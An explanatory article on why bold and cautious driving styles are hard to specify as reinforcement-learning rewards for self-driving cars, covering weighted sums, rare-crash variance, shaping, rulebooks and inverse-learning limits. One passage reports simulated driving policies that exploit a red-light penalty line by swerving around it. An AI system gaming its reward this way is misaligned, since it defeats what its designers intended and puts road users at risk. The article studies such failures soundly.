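# Why Aggressive and Timid Driving Styles Are Hard to Specify as a Reward

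## Driving styles, reward functions and proxies

Driving style is the way a driver handles choices such as how small a gap to accept, how closely to follow the car ahead, how fast to go and how hard to brake. Human drivers develop a style from habit and temperament. A self-driving car can instead learn one through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer then has to use that reward to express how bold or cautious the car should be. Writing a reward that produces one particular human style has turned out to be hard.

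A driver waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, in a country that drives on the right, must decide at each gap whether to go. An aggressive driver takes a four-second gap, and the oncoming driver has to brake. A timid driver lets nine-second gaps pass and waits until the road is empty, while a queue builds up behind. A competent driver waits for the first gap of six or seven seconds and gets across before anyone has to react.

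Those numbers roughly match how people drive. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) cites 1,573 observations of left turns in California, in which 15% of the gaps that drivers accepted were 4.1 seconds or shorter, half were 6 seconds or shorter, and 80% were 8.6 seconds or shorter. Traffic engineers often reduce this spread to one "critical gap", the length above which a waiting driver is likely to go. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) puts it at about six seconds for crossing a road and about four for merging into it from a side road. But neither figure separates aggressive driving from competent driving. Some drivers accept a long gap only because a long one came first, and a sensible driver wants more room in a loaded van in the rain than in a small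 car on a dry road.

### How a car learns from a number

Reinforcement learning chops a drive into short steps. At each step the program receives a state, which is a description of the situation at that instant: the car's speed and place in its lane, the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the colour of the traffic light. It picks an action, such as a certain acceleration and a certain steering angle. The simulator works out what happens next, and the reward function (a rule that the designer has written) turns the step into a single number. The policy is the learned rule that picks the action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over one whole drive:

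G = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … and so on to the last step,

where R is the reward function, s₁ the first state, a₁ the action there and s₂ the state that follows. Other traffic varies from drive to drive, so training aims for the highest return on average. The policy drives over and over, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, train policies this way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope eventually to put one in a real car. At each step, which lasts a tenth of a second, the policy chooses among seven accelerations, from braking at 4 m/s² to speeding up at 4 m/s², and thirteen steering angles. One of their two policies trained on 57 years' worth of simulated driving without any demonstrations of good driving.

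Engineers call choices of this sort low-level behaviour. They include second-by-second acceleration, braking, steering and spacing, but not the choice of route or destination. Some systems learn only high-level decisions, such as when to change lane, and leave acceleration, braking and steering to conventional software. A low-level policy has no single action for accepting a gap in traffic. It makes a left turn through thirty or forty small choices of acceleration and steering, which together determine the gap it accepts. The aggressive and the timid driver at the junction follow the same route and differ only in their low-level behaviour, so the reward has to depend on that behaviour.

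### A typical driving reward

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms that researchers use into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum. With lane-keeping standing in for the traffic rules, it looks like this:

reward = w₁ × progress − w₂ × collision − w₃ × discomfort − w₄ × distance from the lane centre

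The four w's are the reward weights, which set how much each term counts. The reward has to include progress because otherwise the car could avoid crashes by staying parked. *DriveMind* (2025) describes an earlier system whose only reward was a penalty for collisions, and its best strategy was often to stay still.

It takes some arithmetic to see what driving style the reward weights imply. In the reward that Sisask and colleagues use, a car earns 0.25 for each waypoint on its route, and the waypoints lie about five seconds apart at the speed limit. At the highest collision weight, a collision at 10 m/s subtracts 2, which cancels the reward for eight waypoints, or about forty seconds of driving at the speed limit. The car also earns 0.00025 for every step in which it moves along its lane at 2.5 m/s or more, so it gives up 0.0025 a second while waiting at a junction. Acceleration above 3 m/s²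 subtracts up to 0.01 a step, or 0.1 a second.

At the left turn, the full comfort weight penalizes one second of hard acceleration into a short gap as much as forty seconds of waiting. At a hundredth of that weight, the same acceleration is penalized only as much as 0.4 seconds of waiting. These figures leave out the delay in reaching later waypoints, which matters because most training algorithms count later rewards for slightly less. Lowering the weight therefore shifts the car from patience toward lunging at gaps, even though the term is nominally about passenger comfort.

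Sisask and colleagues use this to create traffic with many kinds of driver, drawing most of the weights at random for each simulated car. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, do the same with a weighted sum of collision, off-road, comfort and other terms, and describe the results as driving personas, from cautious to aggressive. The weights clearly affect driving style, but it is a separate question whether anyone can find the weights for a style chosen in advance.

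### Task and style

The car's task is to arrive without a crash, and its style is how it does so. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) compares a style to an adverb that modifies a verb, so its reward has a fixed part for the task plus a weighted sum of style terms that a user can adjust. Psychologists make a related distinction for human drivers. The Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory, a questionnaire that *DISC* (2025) uses, separates driving skill (the ability to control the car and handle complex traffic) from driving style (the driver's habitual patterns), so a timid driver may be highly skilled.

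A reward for the task alone doesn't specify a driving style. Suppose the reward is 1 for arriving, with a penalty only for a collision. A driver who forces a way through a four-second gap and one who waits half a minute for a nine-second gap both receive 1 if they arrive unhurt. Their expected rewards differ only because their chances of crashing differ. Where that difference is tiny, incidental details of the training method determine which style is learned.

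*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) trained a driving policy with a reward based on goal completion, collisions and leaving the road, but not on how smoothly it drove. The policy was tested in 1,000 scenes with many interactions between vehicles. When copies of the same policy drove the other cars, it reached its goal in 96.9% of scenes and caused a collision in 0.5%. Its comfort score was 25 out of 100, which means that it committed about three quarters of the possible violations. A violation is a step with too much acceleration or too much jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

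Driving style is not cleanly separate from the driving task. A simple rule-based planner in the same scenes scored 94 for comfort but reached its goal in only 21% of them, partly because it never leaves its lane. An extremely timid car can wait so long that it fails to arrive, and an extremely aggressive one crashes, so both fail at the task.

Measuring style separately does not solve the problem, because the result depends on what is measured. The benchmark that Distelzweig and colleagues propose gives a drive zero if it fails at the task, and otherwise grades it on alignment with the lane (50%), closeness to the lane centre (30%) and comfort (20%). The grade does not include the gap at the junction, so a car could earn full marks and still make every oncoming driver brake.

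### Proxies, shaping and hacking

A proxy reward is a measurable stand-in for what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a proxy as misspecified if it doesn't rank outcomes in the same order people would. The standard example in driving is speed. Designers want the car to make sensible progress, which is hard to measure, so many reward its speed or the distance it covers in each step. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a car can then collect the reward while driving away from its destination. The problem is subtler for driving style, because a stationary car has a speed of zero whether it is waiting for a good reason or dithering.

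Reward shaping adds reward for behaviour the designer thinks will help, on top of the reward for the outcome itself. Designers use it because the outcome of a drive comes only after hundreds or thousands of steps, and a learner that gets no reward until then learns slowly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) gives the example of a penalty for changing lanes. This penalty discourages the car from moving away from a swerving vehicle, even though it sounds prudent.

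One form of shaping is provably safe in this respect. As *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) recounts, a theorem from 1999 covers extra rewards of the form

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here φ is any score that the designer attaches to states, s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the factor by which the algorithm discounts the next step's reward. Over a whole drive, the φ of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so these terms cancel. The remaining terms depend on where the drive began and, unless the designer sets φ to zero at the end, on where it stopped. If φ is zero at the end, the extra reward can speed up learning but cannot change which policy is best.

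Reward shaping that is guaranteed to preserve the best policy cannot make that policy bolder or more careful. Shaping without the guarantee can change the driving style, but it may change other things too. Knox and colleagues pass on the textbook advice to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. Style seems to fall on the wrong side of that advice, since it describes how to drive. The best reply is probably that people care about style because of its outcomes, such as a frightened passenger or an oncoming driver who had to brake. Knox and colleagues list passenger experience and effects on other road users among the things a driving reward should cover, so style can be part of the reward itself if someone can measure outcomes such as a passenger's fright.

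Reward hacking means scoring well on the written reward in a way that its designer did not want. Some of the cars in Tartu did this at red lights. Their simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, with a penalty for crossing it, but the line does not extend across the oncoming lane. These cars swung into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and went through the junction on red without a penalty. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by one policy in a standard test simulator and attributed about 16% of them to this trick. Most cases of bad style involve no such loophole. A car may dawdle, for example, because the reward weights safety penalties too heavily against everything else.

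### Weights, terms or format

Aggressive and timid driving styles may be hard to specify as a reward because the right weights are hard to find, because the reward is missing terms, or because the reward format itself is unsuitable. Each problem calls for a different remedy.

If the difficulty lies in the weights, the usual reward terms are good enough and only need adjusting, by hand or from data. Distelzweig and colleagues get recognisably different drivers by changing numbers in one formula. Their aggressive setting has a tenth of the collision weight of their normal one, but their normal and cautious settings have the same collision weight and differ in the speed limit, the minimum time to collision, and several smaller weights. In one scene the cautious car waits at the entrance to a junction until the recording ends, whereas the human driver in the recording went straight in. Sony's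 racing agent for the video game Gran Turismo was at times too aggressive and at times too timid, which also fits badly with the idea of a single weight that is too high or too low.

Adding missing terms to the reward would require new measurements. The policies in Tartu get no reward for respecting stop lines. In 63 test scenes, each with one car on a main road and another on a side road behind a stop line, the cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed which car gave way in only one scene. Adjusting the existing weights is unlikely to teach these cars who has priority, because no term in the reward refers to it.

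If no list of reward terms were enough to specify a driving style, the fault would lie in the reward's format, which requires a number for each step that training then adds up. Sisask and colleagues would like to reward yielding, but report that they have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car yielded at a stop line. This is hard to decide because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, and a car that yielded may follow the same path as one that arrived late. Abouelazm and colleagues raise a different concern about fixed weights, that the best ones may vary with the context or the manoeuvre.

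*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a 2022 classification by Pan and colleagues, which divides faulty proxies into misweighting (the right concerns in the wrong proportions), ontological errors (the wrong quantity for the right concern) and scope errors (the right quantity, measured over too small an area or too short a time). Misweighting is a fault in the reward's weights, and the other two are roughly faults in its terms. The classification does not cover faults in the reward's format.

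The evidence on this choice comes from calculations and theorems, an audit of published rewards, training experiments in simulators, rewards that programs learn from people, studies of passengers and drivers, and cars on public roads.

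## How a reward trades progress against safety

Take the driver waiting to turn left and reduce the reward to two terms. Every second of delay costs 1, and a collision costs C. A gap appears in the oncoming traffic. Turning now adds 0.001 to the chance of a collision, while letting the gap pass means waiting 10 seconds for a safe one. Going therefore costs 0.001 × C on average and waiting costs 10, so the best policy goes whenever

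0.001 × C < 10,

which means whenever C is below 10,000. With C = 5,000, going costs 5 on average and the car turns. With C = 20,000, going costs 20 and the car waits.

Suppose the C = 20,000 car reaches the same junction in the rush hour, when the next safe gap is 30 seconds away. The current gap is the same length and just as risky as before, so the expected penalty for going is still 20. The penalty for waiting is now 30, so the car goes. Although the reward hasn't changed, a passenger at a quiet hour would call the car timid and a passenger in the rush hour would call it aggressive. The second passenger would have good reason, because a driver who took that gap twice a day could expect a crash about every 500 days.

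In general, the car goes when

added risk ÷ seconds saved < 1 ÷ C.

A car with C = 20,000 therefore accepts up to a 1-in-20,000 chance of a crash for each second it saves. A designer who wants the car to refuse any gap with a crash risk above 0.001 needs C = 10,000 at the quiet hour and C = 30,000 at the busy one. This isn't obviously a fault in the reward, since a long wait is a better reason to take a risk than a short one. But people usually think of a driver's style as staying the same from one junction to the next, and with a fixed C the risk the car accepts changes with the length of the wait.

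Discounting later rewards can also change the driving style. Suppose each step lasts a tenth of a second and counts for 0.99 as much as the one before. The penalty for delay is 0.1 a step, so its discounted total never exceeds 10, however long the car waits. A collision two seconds away still counts for about four fifths of its full penalty, which makes the expected penalty about 16 in this example. The car with C = 20,000 therefore rejects the gap in rush hour as well, and it would wait at the junction forever if no safer gap came.

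### When crashes are rare

A risk of one in a thousand simplifies the arithmetic but is far too high for an ordinary turn. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. Most collisions kill nobody, so one in a million is a more realistic figure for the added risk of a collision per turn. Going and waiting then earn the same reward when C is 10 million. At C = 20,000, the car would treat this risk as equal to a fiftieth of a second of waiting, and would keep accepting tighter gaps until the risk reached 1 in 2,000.

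So the penalty has to be enormous, and enormous penalties for rare events make learning hard. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, set out the argument for a car learning to overtake. A drive that ends in an accident has a return of −r. Any other drive has a return between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car got past and how smoothly. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the average return by p × r. When that product is tiny, a reckless policy that completes a few more overtakes can beat a careful one. To hold accidents down to p, the designer must therefore make r much larger than 1/p, and for a target of one accident in a billion drives that means a penalty well above a billion. The variance of the return, which measures how widely it scatters around its average, is then roughly

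p × r²,

which is larger than r itself.

The scatter matters because the training algorithm estimates from a sample of drives which changes to the policy would raise the average return, and scatter in the returns becomes error in that estimate. At the junction, with a risk of one in a million and C = 10 million, going brings no penalty almost every time and a penalty of 10 million once in a million times. The average penalty is 10 and the standard deviation is 10,000. Estimating the average to within about 1 takes some 100 million turns. With the original risk of 0.001 and C = 10,000, the average is the same, but 100,000 turns are enough.

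Most batches of training drives will contain no crash. In those batches, going ahead draws no penalty, so training makes the policy bolder. When a batch does include a crash, the huge negative reward pushes the policy away from whatever it did on that drive. A standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, roughly the expected return, from each return before using it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that this doesn't solve the problem, because the baseline is just as hard to estimate. They add that if the probability of an accident on each drive is p, a learner needs 1/p drives on average to have its first one.

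Fast simulators have not removed this objection. One of the Tartu policies was trained on 57 years of simulated driving, or about half a million hours, in which a driver with the human rate of fatal accidents would have half of one on average. But the objection assumes a learner that meets danger only as often as it naturally occurs and gets no signal short of a crash. Designers can give the learner more to learn from by staging dangerous situations more often and penalising near misses, although a near-miss penalty adds a new number that affects style.

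An untrained policy has the opposite problem because it crashes constantly. Knox and colleagues point out that a heavy collision penalty can then teach the car, correctly, that staying parked earns more reward than driving as badly as it does, and it stops learning. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the driving improves. Most published rewards have kept the penalty low throughout training, which means they tolerate crash rates far above those of human drivers.

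### Weights and prices

The two-term reward at the junction is the simplest case of a weighted sum, and what sets the style in a weighted sum is the ratio between the weights. The form of each term matters as well. Abouelazm and colleagues list three common ways to write the safety term:

- a flat penalty, −x for any collision
- a penalty that grows with speed, −x × (speed² + 0.5)
- a penalty on every step in which the time to collision, meaning the time until impact if nobody changes course or speed, falls below a threshold t

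The flat penalty is the same for a nudge in a car park as for a crash at full speed. The speed-dependent penalty is fifty times as large for a collision at 15 m/s as for one at 2 m/s, so a policy can be pushy in slow traffic and careful on fast roads, which is closer to how people drive. The time-to-collision penalty gives the learner a signal long before any crash, and the choice of t then strongly influences the driving style.

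Weighted sums are popular because any standard training algorithm can use them and they are easy to adjust. Distelzweig and colleagues vary ten weights during training and feed them to the policy as input, so after training they can change how it drives by choosing any weights in the range.

The main objection is that nobody knows what the weights should be. Metres of progress, jerk and broken bones have no common unit, and Abouelazm and colleagues find no intuitive guidelines for balancing them. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) found that reward designs rely heavily on trial and error and that changing a design or its parameters could produce a substantially different policy. Adding the terms together also lets enough of one offset any amount of another. If the C = 5,000 car is stuck behind a fallen tree that blocks the road, and a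 collision ends the drive, then driving into the tree gives a higher expected total reward than waiting once the car expects to be there for more than 83 minutes.

A designer can avoid guessing at weights by expressing every term in money. Knox and colleagues propose a reward equal to the expected change in net profit across everyone the drive affects. Death is the hardest term to price, but government agencies use a "value of a statistical life" to convert a small reduction in the risk of death into dollars. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million.

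The designer can work out a driving style from these prices instead of choosing one. If, for illustration, a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, ten seconds are worth 5.6 cents, and the car should take the gap only if doing so adds less than about a 1-in-200-million chance of killing someone. Counting injuries and repairs would lower that limit. If nine other cars are stuck behind, each with one person in it, the delay costs ten times as much and the limit rises to about 1 in 20 million. This seems a point in the method's favour, because a competent driver also feels some pressure from a queue.

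When a reward is measured in money, a designer who wants a gentler car than the prices imply has to put a price on gentleness. The things that matter most for driving style, such as a passenger's fright when the car brakes late, have no official value. Traffic violations are also hard to price, because the penalties include fines, lost time and occasionally prison. A death costs as much as two billion seconds of delay, a ratio large enough to raise the variance problem. Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a driving policy on such a reward.

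### Scores that a crash reduces to zero

Benchmarks for driving software often multiply where a weighted sum would add. nuPlan, a widely used one, grades drives in this way, and so does the benchmark from Distelzweig and colleagues. Written out, its score for a drive is

score = (1 − collision) × (1 − off-road) × goal × (0.5 × alignment + 0.3 × centring + 0.2 × comfort).

The first three factors are outcome tests, each equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The last bracket is the behaviour score, and its weights determine whatever driving style the formula can express.

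Multiplying, unlike adding, ensures that no amount of comfort can make up for a crash on the same drive. It also handles an example from Knox and colleagues, who compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. A reward proportional to distance rates the two equally. With the outcome tests, the taxi that stops halfway gets nothing, while the other still scores on half its trips.

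The formula is much laxer about crashes than it looks, though. A crash reduces the score to 0, but so does failing to arrive before time runs out. Suppose a cautious policy never crashes but runs out of time waiting at a junction in 5% of drives, while a bold one always arrives unless it crashes. If their behaviour scores are equal, the bold policy has the higher average as long as it crashes in fewer than 5% of drives. Every drive scores between 0 and 1, which keeps the variance small but also means that a one-in-a-million risk barely affects the average. Distelzweig and colleagues use the score only to grade policies that they trained on other rewards, which is probably the right use for it.

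### Hard limits

In the 2016 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues dealt with the variance problem by taking safety out of the reward. A learned policy sets what they call desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to, go ahead of or keep clear of each nearby vehicle. A conventional planner then looks for the path that best meets those desires without leaving the road or coming too close to anyone. Since the planner rules out dangerous paths whatever the desires are, the reward no longer needs a billion-point penalty. The researchers tested this on a stretch of road where vehicles from two sides must cross one another's path, but they used proprietary software and data, and they describe the result as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

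A year later they published a set of limits under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its best-known rule gives the distance that a car must keep from the one in front:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ the speed of the car in front and ρ the response time. The formula assumes a bad case. The car in front brakes as hard as B, the car behind accelerates at a until it responds, and it then brakes at b. Both cars come to a stop, and d is the distance that just keeps them apart.

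Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that obeys the rule and brakes as required once the distance becomes unsafe never hits the car ahead, provided the car ahead brakes no harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification study of the model, gives safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving toward each other.

The theorem holds for any parameter values, but those values determine how timid or bold the car is. If both cars travel at 15 m/s, with a response time of half a second, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the required distance is about 26 metres. If b is raised to 6 because the car has good brakes, the distance drops to 15 metres. If b stays at 4 but B grows without limit, so that the car in front might stop dead, the distance rises to 40 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017) warn that a very large B makes for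 extremely defensive driving that blocks traffic, and they want regulators to set the values. They also reject the idea that a careful car must never affect anyone else, because a car that changed lane only when nobody had to adjust would hold everyone up.

Hard limits are the best solution here to rare crashes, but they do little to specify a driving style because they only define what the car may not do. Within the limits, the reward still determines how the car drives, and if it favours progress, training will tend to produce a car that drives at the limits. Every car with the same limits then follows at the same minimum distance, even though nobody may have chosen that style. Zhu and Zhao also describe balancing an optimal policy against hard constraints as an unsolved problem.

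### Ranked rules

A designer can also rule out some trade-offs entirely. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a drive violates it, such as the time spent above the speed limit. A rulebook ranks the rules by priority. Drive x is at least as good as drive y if, for every rule that x violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. When the ranking is complete, drives are compared the way words are alphabetized, where a later letter counts only if all the earlier ones are equal.

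The order itself can set the style. In one of their experiments the car has to pass a stationary vehicle. One rule penalises it for leaving its lane, and another penalises it by

max(0, C₀ − distance to the vehicle),

where C₀ is the clearance that the designer wants. With clearance ranked first, the car crosses the lane line and leaves plenty of room. With lane keeping ranked first, it stays in its lane and squeezes past. A passenger would notice the difference at once, and the designer got it by swapping two lines in a list, without tuning a weight. The authors also suggest learning values such as C₀ from local drivers, with the safety rules above them as protection against bad data.

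Ranking goals works badly when risks are small. The illustrative rulebook that Censi and colleagues give for a taxi ranks safety first and comfort and progress last. If the top rule measures the probability of a collision, the car at the left turn will reject any gap that carries any risk, however long the wait, and turn only when the road is empty. Ignoring risks below some threshold avoids this, but the threshold then determines how aggressively the car drives. Abouelazm and colleagues similarly criticize a driving policy trained on ranked goals because each goal needed a hand-tuned threshold.

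Rulebooks can still involve weights, because they allow rules of equal rank, which the designer may merge into a weighted sum. Censi and colleagues merge two such rules for a lane change near a junction. One penalizes changing lanes too late and the other penalizes turning the wheel, and the car's path depends on their relative weights. The team's production system had about 15 rules, but they estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, down to not scaring farm animals, would take about 200, in a dozen priority groups. The average group would then hold well over a dozen rules, many of which the designer could weight against each other.

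### Distances and other people's time

Two further encodings aim at style directly. Capobianco and colleagues, who trained the Gran Turismo agent, gave it a margin to keep around other cars, and their penalty at each step is

min(0, d₁ − m₁) + min(0, d₂ − m₂),

summed over the cars nearby. Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the other car lengthwise and sideways, and m₁ and m₂ are the margins, which range up to 2 metres and 1 metre. If a rival is 1.2 metres behind and 0.4 metres to the side, the largest margins give a penalty of 1.4, while margins of 0.5 and 0.25 metres give none. The policy receives the margins as inputs, and in the game smaller ones produced bolder racing.

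Distance margins are easy for a designer to picture. They also give the learner a signal at every step in close traffic, not just after a crash. But how dangerous a given distance is depends on speed. An oncoming car that is four seconds away at 15 m/s is still 60 metres off, so a two-metre margin has no effect when the driver at the junction must decide whether to go. A margin of about 60 metres would catch the oncoming car, but it would also penalise driving past a row of parked vehicles. Because a short distance is often harmless, Abouelazm and colleagues prefer time to collision, which is seldom short when the car is safe.

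Much of what makes driving aggressive is its effect on other people, and a reward can include that too. Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the weight that a person gives to others' interests, and Wilko Schwarting and colleagues applied the idea to self-driving cars in 2019. It is usually written as an angle φ:

reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × others' reward.

At φ = 0 the car is purely selfish, and at 45 degrees it weighs others equally with itself. Suppose, ignoring crash risk, that turning now saves the car 10 seconds but makes three oncoming drivers brake, delaying each by 4 seconds. The selfish car goes, while the 45-degree car waits because the others would lose 12 seconds in total. Neither a collision penalty nor a term for the car's own progress captures this difference. The 2016 merging reward had a similar element, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted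 it to count the comfort of all the other vehicles in the scene.

It is hard to say who the others are and what they want. In a simulator the designer can measure everyone's delay, but on a road the car has to estimate it, and annoyance or alarm is harder to estimate than delay. Whether the car turns also depends on who is counted. If two more cars join the queue behind, and each would also save 10 seconds, the others gain 8 seconds in total when the car turns. Even a car at 90 degrees, whose reward counts only other people, then pulls out in front of the oncoming traffic.

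## Formal limits on what a reward can say about style

Several theorems are about how much of a driving style a reward can express. Most concern small, idealised worlds, where a policy picks one of a few actions in each of a few states, so applying them to driving takes some care. Some describe problems that a designer will meet, while others rule out only styles that nobody is likely to want.

### Reasons for caution

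The driver at the left turn faces a gap that adds 0.001 to the chance of a collision. If the driver waits 10 seconds instead of taking it, the collision penalty C must be above 10,000. If the same driver takes an equally risky gap to avoid a 30-second wait, C must also be below 30,000. Watching more junctions would narrow this range.

But watching a driver at any number of junctions would not reveal what the driver cares about. A driver with C = 20,000 and an accurate sense of risk weighs an expected penalty of 20 against the wait. So does a driver with C = 5,000 who thinks every gap is four times as dangerous as it is. The two behave identically everywhere. Their rewards lead to different behavior only when a car uses them and judges the risk correctly. The car then waits the ten seconds if C = 20,000 but goes if C = 5,000.

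Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from examples of behaviour, but a large set of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this problem degeneracy in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Adding a shaping term of the form γφ(s′) − φ(s) to a reward also leaves the behaviour unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in one fixed environment, behaviour determines the reward only up to such terms and up to changes on events that never happen. The proof assumes a driver who usually, but not always, picks the better action.

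Most of this ambiguity does no harm if the car will drive in the conditions where the driver was observed. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, for most kinds of data, every reward that fits leads to the same best policies in the original environment. But they also proved that when the learned reward is used in a new environment, it can be practically anything wherever that environment responds differently to the same action. For example, demonstrations on dry roads don't determine how bad a skid is, which matters when the car drives on ice.

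More varied demonstrations make the reward easier to identify. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an observer who can choose the environments needs only a few of them to recover the reward as fully as theory allows. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that two sufficiently different environments are enough to recover it up to a constant. Both results assume that the observer knows how the driver chooses actions based on the reward.

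*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent is rational, and any reward then fits any behaviour. A driver who wants to arrive safely and is good at it behaves exactly like one who wants to crash but always does the opposite of what would cause a crash. Observing the driver in more environments doesn't separate the two explanations, and neither does preferring the simpler one, because the second is about as simple as the first. The observer therefore has to assume something about how people err. The extreme case is a worry only in principle, since nobody will think a careful driver is trying to crash, but the driver who overestimates risk fourfold is a practical problem.

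A small experiment suggests such drivers exist. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, put ten people in a driving simulator and asked them to follow an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the car ahead picked a manoeuvre at random, with a 30% chance of braking. One participant stayed about three car lengths back, and another about six. The model that best fitted the cautious participant treated braking as 50% to 85% likely. It predicted that person's following distance about 22% better than a model with accurate probabilities, even though the two models had very similar cost weights. Singh and colleagues conclude that weights alone can't account for such differences in style. But they fitted each model to a minute of driving, and the fit doesn't establish whether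 the participant believed braking was likely or was just preparing for the worst.

### A middle style that no weights select

Suppose a designer scores three policies for progress and safety. The reckless one gets (10, 0), the timid one (0, 10) and the moderate one (4, 4). The designer looks for reward weights that will select the moderate one.

| Weights (progress, safety) | Reckless | Moderate | Timid |
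|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

No choice of weights makes the moderate policy score highest. If the weights add up to 1, the moderate policy always scores 4, while the better of the two extreme policies always scores at least 5.

A car that tosses a coin before each drive, and is reckless on heads and timid on tails, averages (5, 5). This beats the moderate policy's (4, 4) on both scores, which could justify rejecting the moderate policy. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that when policies may randomise in this way, weighted sums can reach every efficient trade-off, meaning every one where no other policy does better on one score without doing worse on another. However, the coin-tossing car is still reckless on half its drives, so its driving style is not moderate.

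A nonlinear objective can pick the middle, but only if the designer applies it to each drive separately. If the designer scores each drive by the lower of its two marks, the moderate policy gets 4 and the coin-tosser gets 0 every time. If the designer averages across drives first and then takes the lower mark, the coin-tosser wins again with 5. Nonlinear objectives also make training harder. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that they break the additivity standard algorithms rely on, since the value of what comes next no longer simply adds to what the car has collected so far. That is one reason linear weights are still, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), by far the most popular choice. In grid-world tests in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a learner with eleven linear weightings missed the in-between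 solutions, while an algorithm that tracks many trade-offs at once found most of them.

How often this happens in driving depends on whether moderate policies really score so badly. At the left turn they probably don't, because waiting for a six-second gap instead of a four-second one removes much of the risk and adds little delay. A moderate policy at (6, 6) scores highest whenever the weight on progress is between 0.4 and 0.6. Sometimes moderate policies score badly because of how a term is defined, and the remedy is to change the term. For example, a safety term that fails any drive in which the time to collision drops below three seconds treats 2.9 seconds like 0.5, so a mildly assertive driver scores no better on safety than a reckless one.

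A reward is more likely to have a narrow range of weights that select the moderate policy than to have none. If the moderate policy scores (5.1, 5.1), the weight on progress must be between 0.49 and 0.51 to select it. At 0.48 the designer gets the timid car, and at 0.52 the reckless one. Searching for that range would look just like the trial and error that Zhu and Zhao describe.

### Rankings, limits and attitudes to risk

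Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a reward computed one step at a time can rank all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several goals only if that rule amounts to a weighted sum. Such a reward cannot reproduce a rulebook that ranks safety strictly above progress, because however large the collision penalty is, saving one second will outweigh a small enough added risk of collision.

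Skalse and Abate set a strict requirement, that the reward rank every policy correctly, including bad ones. It is easy to write a reward that only makes one chosen policy the best. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) does this with a reward of +1 whenever the car does what that policy would do and −1 otherwise. But a designer who can write that reward already has the policy and needs no training. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones.

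Limits on averages also fail the test, though here a reward arguably gives the better result. Suppose a car should be as quick as possible while keeping its average crash risk at or below one in a million per drive. In town, a calm style has a risk of 1 in a million and saves 1 minute, while a bold style has a risk of 1.5 in a million and saves 3 minutes. The rule selects the calm style. Now suppose half the car's drives are on an empty motorway with a risk of 0.1 in a million. The averages become 0.55 for calm and 0.8 for bold, both within the limit, so the rule selects the bold style in town because the motorway is quiet. A reward can't produce this reversal, because the motorway drives add the same amount to the total for each style, and few passengers would want the reversal anyway. A limit on each manoeuvre, like a minimum following distance, avoids the problem.

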